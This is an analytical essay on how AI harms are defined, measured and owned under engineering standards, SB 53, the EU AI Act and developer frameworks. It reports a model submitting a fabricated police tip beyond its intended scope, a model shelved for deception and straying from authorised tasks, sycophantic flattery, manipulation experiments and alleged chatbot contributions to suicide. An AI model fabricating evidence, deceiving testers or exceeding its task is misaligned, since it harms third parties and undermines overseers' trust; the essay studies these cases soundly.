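The classifier's job, as Anthropic describes it, would probably not have covered an incident on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so its internet access was intended. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model completed and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed in the tip to recall "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

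Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. The police learned of it on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic published its account two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which models had exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction on data. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

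Whether the model malfunctioned depends on how one reads its instructions. Anthropic had forbidden it to open accounts or log in to them, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, which Bot Mutiny quotes. The model broke a rule if inventing evidence in a murder case counts as destructive, but if the problem is the omission, this was a specification error. A temporary worker with the same instructions would have known not to invent evidence. On either reading the case is misalignment, since the developers plainly did not intend the model to do this.

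The same facts give different answers under different definitions.

| Definition | Does the false tip count? |
|---|---|
| Guide 51, harm | No |
| Guide 51, hazardous event | Arguably |
| California's SB 53, reportable incident | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | No |
| Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems | No |

Under Guide 51, the tip caused no harm because it injured nobody and damaged nothing. It was arguably a hazardous event, which only has to be capable of causing harm. Detectives might have looked for a man on the street that the tip named, and officers might have stopped the wrong person and hurt him. Each step is unlikely, and a strict engineer might say the chain of events is too long. The spam filter stopped this sequence at the start, but nobody had installed it to catch invented witnesses. An engineer would therefore not rely on it next time and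 would log the event as a near miss.

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but this incident caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This model deceived the police, not its developer, and the tip hardly showed such a risk. A breach of fundamental rights is the closest match among the outcomes that make an incident serious under the AI Act, but the tip named no suspect and went to a police force outside the EU. If a model had accused a real person in Lyon and the police had arrested him, the provider would have had to consider whether his rights had been breached.

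The OECD's definition of an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, fits best, but it carries no duty to report. The headline on Slashdot's story, *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), also mentioned a White House mandate for AI companies to report security incidents. A false entry in a form that anyone may fill in is not a security incident in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic's policy doesn't cover the case either, because a false tip doesn't raise the odds of a global catastrophe. The company's Usage Policy covers some lesser concerns, but it applies to customers, and here Anthropic was running the model itself. Anthropic still notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, apparently by choice. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable",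 but none of these definitions set a deadline for doing either.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Misalignment can stop a release before the model does any harm. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

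OpenAI treated deception as a defect in the product, much as engineers would. Engineers reject a cut-out that fails its acceptance test without waiting for a tank to burst or working out whether the damage would exceed a billion dollars.

An engineer can look up the standard that the cut-out failed, but OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming" without defining "sufficiently minimal". An outsider therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the company would stop a similar model next year.

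A failed alignment test is easier to interpret than a passed one. A model that deceives its testers can deceive people, whatever its reasons. If the next version passes, the developers may have corrected its aims, or they may have taught it what the testers reward.

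## Whether manipulation, psychological harm and slow harm can be assessed

OpenAI could once have held back a model for being too persuasive. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. Goldman and Kahn note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

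OpenAI also tested for persuasion, and reported in August 2024 that GPT-4o's written political arguments had beaten professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not on average. It rated the model's persuasion risk as just inside medium. Eight months later it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

### Out of one framework and into another

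OpenAI did not say which of its five tests persuasion had failed. Severity is the most likely, because the same sentence refers to the company's definition of severe harm, and a propaganda campaign could swing an election without causing deaths or economic damage on that scale.

OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state bills on labelling where content comes from. None of these measures requires testing the model before release.

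Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their systems came close to posing them.

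An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the decision on the grounds that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and has more mixed effects than help with a weapon. OpenAI's earlier tests are evidence against the first point. The second is stronger, because chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a test of persuasive power cannot show how people will use it. But cybersecurity skills also serve both attackers and defenders, and OpenAI still tracks those.

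Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. The company based this level on its earlier research into how AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reported this addition alongside OpenAI's removal. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also lists persuasion and manipulation among the seven areas it assesses.

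The two companies probably disagreed more about what counts as severe harm than about manipulation. Google DeepMind sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars lost, so damage to a democracy can qualify. It agrees that manipulation works slowly, and its framework cites the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against demanding security for models that can manipulate people. OpenAI's immediacy test can exclude a slow risk altogether, whereas Google DeepMind still includes it but asks for less demanding precautions.

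OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, in the compliance framework it wrote after the EU's Code of Practice had named the risk. It still calls its approach exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of the framework's three other risks but not yet of manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible because an influence operation depends on fake accounts and a receptive audience, which a laboratory test does not include. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and OpenAI cannot monitor people who run one of its downloadable models on their own computers.

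### Testing manipulation on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, partly answers the anonymous researcher's claim that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release. It describes nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning. If a chatbot frightens a man into choosing a savings account, he suffers what the paper calls process harm, even if the account suits him, because the chatbot bypassed his judgment. He also suffers outcome harm if the choice is bad for him.

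Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. In about half of the conversations they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in the other half they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

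Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the American policy study, for example, they could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had made up the group and later disclosed this.

The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. If 30 of 100 card readers and 45 of 100 chatbot users changed sides, the odds would be 30 to 70 and 45 to 55. The odds ratio would be (45 ÷ 55) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

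| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Investment | Both versions changed more opinions and led more people to stake their bonus |
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures, but not more donations |
| Supplements | The version told to manipulate reversed more opinions; the other version strengthened fewer |

An automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies on public policy when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not. The model was about equally persuasive on policy either way. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with fewer changes of opinion, while disparaging other people was associated with more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number they tested, so some may be due to chance. Still, a company that counted only manipulative techniques could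 badly misjudge its model's influence.

The measure of outcomes has the opposite problem, because it counts every change of opinion, including changes that good arguments produced. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model may have done well on investments partly because people learned more from a conversation than they could from cards. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on British volunteers may be of little use in predicting effects on Indian users.

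The studies left out companionship, romance and mental health, where people may be easiest to manipulate. They also left out the use of AI to write propaganda for others to spread, although influence operations are central to OpenAI's definition of the risk. No participants came to real harm, since no ethics board would allow a study to cause it.

A model that can change opinions will not necessarily cause a disaster. Suppose chatbots changed the votes of 1 in 200 people in an electorate of 10 million. Those 50,000 votes would decide the election only if it was close, so the harm would depend on the margin, which no test of the model can measure.

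### How Google applied the test

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a company can use such a study in a release decision. Google had 421 people in Britain talk to a model instructed to persuade them, while another 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures but not significantly more so than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not come near its alert threshold, the point at which Google looks more closely at whether a model is approaching the critical level.

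Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide. This did not count towards the critical level because the framework considers only outcome harm. By Akbulut and colleagues' account, the new model was doing more of the other kind of harm. A company could reasonably leave that out of a framework for disasters, but it would matter a lot to someone who uses Gemini for advice every day.

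Outside researchers have measured whether models will try to persuade people at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 four leading models tried almost every time on conspiracy theories and less often on plainly harmful topics. GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini models have become worse. Developers can evidently change this behaviour between versions, so a minimum standard for it would be practical.

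### Emotional reliance and suicidal users

Psychological harm can also occur when nobody intends to influence the user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. They were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less.

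However, participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial could compare kinds of use but could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its chief executive put weekly users at 800 million that month, which makes each share 1.2 million people. Both estimates depend on how OpenAI defined and detected the signs, and the first doesn't measure how many users became suicidal because of ChatGPT.

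OpenAI found that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated answers on mental health agreed in only 71–77% of cases, so the meaning of "as intended" is open to dispute. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, but it did not say what score a model would need.

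Finding out how many people a chatbot has harmed is much harder. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, 72,000 of a chatbot's 800 million users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it caused another 500 deaths, the total would rise by 0.7%, and a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year would need more than three billion people in each group.

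A trial limited to people at risk of suicide could be far smaller, but it would expose them to a product that the researchers suspect of harming them. An assessor therefore has to judge the chatbot mainly by its replies, much as engineers judge software mainly by how carefully people built it.

### What the lawsuits add

A jury can decide whether a product probably contributed to a particular person's death without knowing how often such deaths occur.

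Several people have sued OpenAI in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, apparently about the same case, says the mother blames the chatbot's design. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

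Three more suits followed on 16 October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, died by suicide after three months of conversations in which ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two suits say that the chatbot caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering. Their lawyers expect all three suits to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group already before a San Francisco court.

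Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that, in another October case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If they are right, her death was harm under every edition of Guide 51, but it did not involve the weapons, cyberattacks or AI research that OpenAI tracks.

All of these are allegations. They cannot provide a rate of harm, because lawyers choose the strongest cases and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. They are more useful for identifying hazards. Several plaintiffs describe the same sequence, in which a vulnerable person talks to the chatbot for months and it goes along with or deepens a dangerous belief. A developer could turn that sequence into a test, which would have to use extended conversations because single questions would miss the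 pattern.

### Fifty-one deaths or five hundred

Even if every plaintiff won, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

Suppose a model gives a man expert help with nerve gas, and he kills 51 people in a railway station. That incident passes the threshold. Now suppose the 500 extra suicides in the earlier example followed separate conversations over a year. The death toll is almost ten times as high, but none of the incidents passes, because each has only one victim.

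The rule makes it easier to establish who is responsible. After an attack on a station, investigators have a date, a list of victims and a chain of events they can trace to the model. The developer also knows what it must report and when the deadline starts. With 500 separate suicides, someone would have to weigh the chatbot's part in each death against illness, debt or the end of a marriage. If the law counted every death a chatbot might have contributed to, any product with hundreds of millions of users could pass 50 deaths within days, and the threshold would no longer single out catastrophes.

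The drawback of this rule is that it doesn't take into account that all 500 conversations involve the same model. Engineers would look for a systematic fault. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the whole fleet because the same software was involved in both crashes. A lawyer could perhaps argue that releasing a faulty chatbot update is the single incident, but a developer planning its safety work probably wouldn't read the law that way.

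Lawmakers could keep the rule for attacks and add a second one for faults. The second rule might apply when deaths linked to one version of a model exceed the number expected without it. Medicines regulators do something similar when they collect reports of side effects and look for a pattern. Judging by the figures on suicide, an effect would have to be large for such a rule to catch it. The rule would probably have missed the 500 deaths, but it might catch a version that doubled the risk for some identifiable group.

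### Harm without an event

Some of the harms people fear from AI don't occur as separate incidents that can be counted. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power and no attacker uses one. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

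If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to replace people with it, and those that refuse will fall behind. People then lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. They may still vote, but a government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to them. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies with more economic power can lobby for rules that suit them and pay for media that defend those rules. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become irreversible and might leave people unable to secure even their basic needs.

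States funded by oil offer some support for this argument. Many depend little on their taxpayers and give them little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a strong democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters. The argument's weakest step is assuming that people would not use their remaining power to stop the process. People have passed laws against slow harms before, such as air pollution, though usually after many had fallen ill.

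The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts decisive risk, in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe more or less at once, with accumulative risk, in which many lesser harms weaken society until it cannot withstand a shock. In her scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations erode trust in official instructions and leave the economy fragile. A cyberattack on the power grid that a healthy society would survive could then lead to collapse.

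An investigator would blame the cyberattack, just as an engineer might blame a pressure surge for bursting a tank that had been corroding for years. If Kasirzadeh is right, developers cannot neatly separate catastrophic risks from social ones, because the social ones help determine whether a shock becomes a catastrophe. But she describes a scenario without estimating its probability, and societies have often learned from small shocks and become stronger.

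### Which of OpenAI's tests these risks fail

OpenAI has not published a result for each test, so the verdicts below are a reading of its wording.

| Test | Swinging an election | Harm to suicidal users | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Severe | Probably fails | Fails at 500 deaths | Passes | Passes |
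| Net new | Disputed | Disputed | Passes | Partly |
| Immediate or irremediable | Passes | Probably fails | Passes if irreversible | Passes |

The two slow risks fail OpenAI's criteria because no test of a model's abilities closely tracks their potential for harm. They could still meet the last criterion despite being slow, since Kulveit and colleagues expect an outcome that nobody can reverse and Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden collapse. For harm to suicidal users, testers can measure how a chatbot replies, but the deaths may never reach the thousands, and the company could change the model once it noticed them.

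A better measure could make manipulation easier to assess. A company might limit how many more people change their opinion after talking to a model than after reading a fixed set of cards. That limit would also penalise a model for teaching well, so testers should check how many false beliefs people hold after the conversation. These measures would meet the measurability test about as well as OpenAI's measures of AI self-improvement do, because the consequences of self-improvement are also hard to predict. Manipulation would probably still fail the severity test, however well it is measured. It would fit more easily under a lower threshold, such as Google DeepMind's tracked levels, but the company has not set a tracked level for manipulation.

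For suicidal users, an assessor could use the gas tank calculation, in which each surge in pressure is a demand on the cut-out. Based on OpenAI's figures, at least 1.2 million conversations a week appear to place a similar demand on ChatGPT. If it replied badly in 9% of them, as in the difficult tests, it would give 108,000 bad replies a week. The real number is probably much lower, because most conversations are easier than the tests. The assessor could then set a tolerable rate, such as one dangerous reply in 10,000 of these conversations, and a model that exceeded it would not be released. Most of these users are not trying to defeat the safeguards, so past failure rates should predict future ones better than they do for people seeking weapons.

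There is no figure for how often a dangerous reply leads to a death. Engineers would want one to choose a tolerable rate of such replies, but a company could set a cautious limit without it, as it might for a medical device with a fault that has not yet killed anyone.

Assessing gradual disempowerment requires measurements of society, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or the number of official decisions that a person still reviews. These figures could provide a warning years ahead, but OpenAI could not use them to decide whether to release its next model, because one release might change them too little to detect and every developer's products would affect them together.

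## Who is responsible for the harms left out

Measuring a harm protects people only if someone has to act on the result. Engineers give that job to a risk owner. The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, reproduces ISO's definition of the role as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The owner needs both accountability and authority. If the gas tank bursts, the maintenance supervisor may get the blame, but he did not own the risk if he had no power to shut the tank down, and neither did a director who had that power but will never have to answer for the burst.

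Britain's test of whether a safeguard takes grossly disproportionate effort for the risk it reduces is called ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traces the test to a 1949 judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. The judgment required owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of a safeguard. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five people from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150.

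This test asks more of an owner than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose again that a better cut-out on the gas tank prevents 0.0098 bursts a year, and that each burst costs the owner £2 million and kills a worker. If the owner values the worker's life at another £2 million, the better cut-out is worth

0.0098 × £4 million = £39,200 a year.

A safety measure that costs £60,000 a year and brings about £40,000 in benefits fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the owner would probably still have to pay for it, because the cost is only about one and a half times the benefit. HSE sets no fixed multiple, but it expects owners to spend more relative to the benefit when the risk is larger.

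HSE's inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice instead of weighing risk against sacrifice. For a new technology with no settled practice, the company has to do that weighing. HSE also warns that a high standard does not bind everyone just because a few employers have adopted it. Frontier AI is in roughly this position, since a handful of companies have invented most of the practice and no regulator has said which parts of it are the minimum.

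Feakins and colleagues think developers already accept residual risks implicitly, for example when they publish safety documents with a new model. They recommend hazard logs, in which engineers record each hazard and can assign somebody to reduce it. A developer could use such a log to make a particular person responsible for reducing sycophancy.

Someone can reasonably be said to own an AI harm if they have a duty to act on it, the power to stop or change a release because of it, and liability if it happens anyway. Without the duty, a company can choose to act only when doing so suits it. A body without the power can only publish its concerns, and an owner who faces no liability has little to lose by accepting too much risk.

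### Who decides inside the companies

Developers come closest to naming who is responsible for the risks in their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models make the added risk small. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost any decision to go ahead.

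Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably change that. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". It says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities across the organisation, but outsiders cannot tell from its framework who holds them.

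The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can meet its duty to allocate responsibility by dividing it among four parties:

| Role | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Owning the risk | The executives whose work creates it, such as the head of research |
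| Supporting and monitoring the owners | An executive with no responsibility for research or products |
| Checking that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit |

The arrangement resembles that of a chemical plant, where the person who runs the process is responsible for its dangers and someone with no production target monitors them.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53. But this does not require the developer to address harms that its framework leaves out.

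### What the other channels can stop

The developers send the remaining harms elsewhere, and the channels they name have much less power over a release.

| Channel | What it does | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | Tell customers what they may not do | None, since they bind people who already have the product |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Describes how models should behave, and guides training | Indirect, with no minimum score in the Preparedness Framework |
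| Anthropic's societal impacts research | Studies how people use Claude and what follows | None stated in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google's AI Principles | Set aims for AI across the company | Possibly some, through internal reviews |

Google DeepMind notes that other kinds of risk management may lead to stricter measures than its framework requires, so another process inside Google can evidently change what the company releases. The standard behind that process became looser in February 2025, when Google removed from its principles a list of applications it would not pursue. Google now aims to develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

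An engineer would find that test too easy to pass. A chatbot that helps a hundred million people with their homework probably does more good than harm, even if it also deepens some users' delusions. Under ALARP, its owner would still have to adopt any safeguard against the delusions unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports raise a similar question because they explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks, though they also describe its safeguards.

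OpenAI has gone further than its framework at least once. In spring 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. It then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over failed alignment tests was consistent with that promise.

The companies have the power to act on lesser harms but no assigned duty to do so. OpenAI, for example, tests its models for emotional reliance, but its Frontier Governance Framework does not assign anyone to decide what to do if a model fails, because emotional reliance is not one of the four risks it covers.

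### What governments can stop

A regulator does not own a risk in the engineers' sense. HSE can order a dangerous plant to stop work, but the company that runs the plant still has to make it safe. The regulator makes this a duty that the company cannot drop when it becomes inconvenient.

Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the EU has given a public body broad powers of this kind over general-purpose models.

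These powers could apply to some of the harms that developers leave out. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and society. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of many users might qualify, though the AI Office would have to show that the risk came from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that it didn't, because much weaker chatbots also flatter people.

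The rules on reporting incidents set a lower threshold for harm. A developer that follows the European Commission's Code must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. It has 15 days to report serious harm to somebody's mental or physical health, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. A single suicide is enough, so developers would have to report all 500 deaths that fell outside California's definition of catastrophe if the deaths happened in the EU and the developers learned of the connection. The Code also requires developers to report connected patterns, which may include near misses, so the AI Office can notice when hundreds of separate conversations share one fault.

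It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to do so. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They wrote in July 2025 that staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They had also drafted the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the number of covered models could soon reach the hundreds.

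Britain and the United States rely on institutes that test models. The same experts observed that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center tests models under voluntary agreements.

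Both institutes therefore concentrate on roughly the dangers that developers already track. This is reasonable because a government knows things about weapons that a company does not, and a second opinion on a catastrophic risk is worth having. But it means that public money is mostly spent re-examining the harms for which responsibility is already clearest.

### Regulators with a sector, and regulators without one

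Much of the remaining work falls to regulators that existed before frontier AI. In McDermid and colleagues' shipping example, a coastguard agency would assess a language model that plans a ship's voyage, because the agency already knows what makes a voyage dangerous. But it has neither the legal powers nor the staff to consider what the same model does outside shipping.

No such agency is clearly responsible for general-purpose chatbots. If a company sells an app that tells people with epilepsy how to change their medication, the app will normally count as a medical device, and a regulator can demand evidence before anyone uses it. If someone asks ChatGPT how to change their epilepsy medication, the answer can do the same harm, but medical device law usually doesn't apply, because it depends on the purpose the maker offers the product for.

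Regulators sometimes stretch their existing powers. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In effect, a privacy regulator had stopped a product over the risk of psychological harm. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, but did not order them to stop anything.

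Among the harms left out, responsibility is best established for discrimination. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race is liable under equality law in Europe and the United States, whether a manager or a model made the choice. The software's supplier may be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's lawsuit proceed against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. But rejected applicants have to suspect discrimination before they complain, and most never see how the model treated anyone else.

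### Europe's new liability rules

Liability can make up for a missing regulator, because a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* updates the rules on liability for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

A claimant can recover only for certain kinds of damage:

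- death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, with exceptions such as property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

This list is close to the engineering definition of harm, but it adds data and excludes environmental damage unless it affects someone's property. Nobody can bring a claim under the directive for discrimination, a lost job or a manipulated election, although national laws may offer other routes.

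Including psychological damage could matter a great deal for chatbots. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, expect it to allow claims from people who previously had no remedy because they had no physical injury. But the damage must be medically recognized, so it has to be much more serious than the frustration and sadness that Fearnley and colleagues want safety assessors to count. This requirement also means that courts don't have to define psychological harm themselves, since a psychiatrist's diagnosis will usually decide whether a person has suffered it.

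Suppose a student in Lyon develops psychosis after months of conversations with a chatbot. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so she does not have to show that anything malfunctioned. The court considers how people could foreseeably use the chatbot, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release.

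A claimant would mainly struggle to get evidence, because the developer holds the test results. Under European Union rules, if she shows that her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that the product was likely defective and that the defect likely caused the harm. The court must then presume both unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

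The developer has a defence if, while it controlled the product, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Because this defence depends on what science could have revealed, a company gains nothing under it by choosing not to look for defects, which partly corrects the incentive to leave psychological harm unmeasured. The developer might also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive's definition of a product does not mention. European courts will have to decide how far that argument applies to a product whose main function is to produce text.

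The directive also prevents a company from using its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. A company's liability does not shrink because a third party contributed to the damage, so the maker of a defective baby monitor could not avoid liability by blaming a hacker. However, the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone injured by an AI model released this way may have nobody to sue under it.

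American claimants have to rely mainly on state law, and judges have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The cases against OpenAI raise related questions.

### When insurers decline the risk

Insurers have long made other people's machines safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting and insuring boilers in Connecticut in 1866, and because it had to pay for explosions, it had a reason to prevent them. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover a chatbot, or charge more, if the chatbot failed a test of how it responds to suicidal users.

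Some insurers are reducing their cover for AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion would have to buy separate cover or pay for an injury its chatbot caused.

One reason for insurers to be cautious is that copies of a model fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a £100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay £10 million a year and will rarely pay more than £13 million. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single fault hits them all at once. The average cost is still £10 million a year, but when the fault occurs the insurer owes £1 billion. That loss could bankrupt the insurer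 even if it set the price correctly.

When an insurance policy excludes a harm, the owner is still liable for it, but the insurer no longer has a financial reason to inspect for it, and victims' compensation depends on whether the business that harmed them can pay.

### Who holds each harm

The table applies the ownership test to six harms that developers' frameworks mostly leave out. "Empty" means no organization has a clear and general responsibility for the harm, even if some people study it or could act on part of it.

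| Harm | Who assesses it | Who can stop or change a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment below the catastrophic level | Developers, by their own standards | Developers; the EU, if the risk is systemic | The customer, unless contract or liability law shifts the loss |
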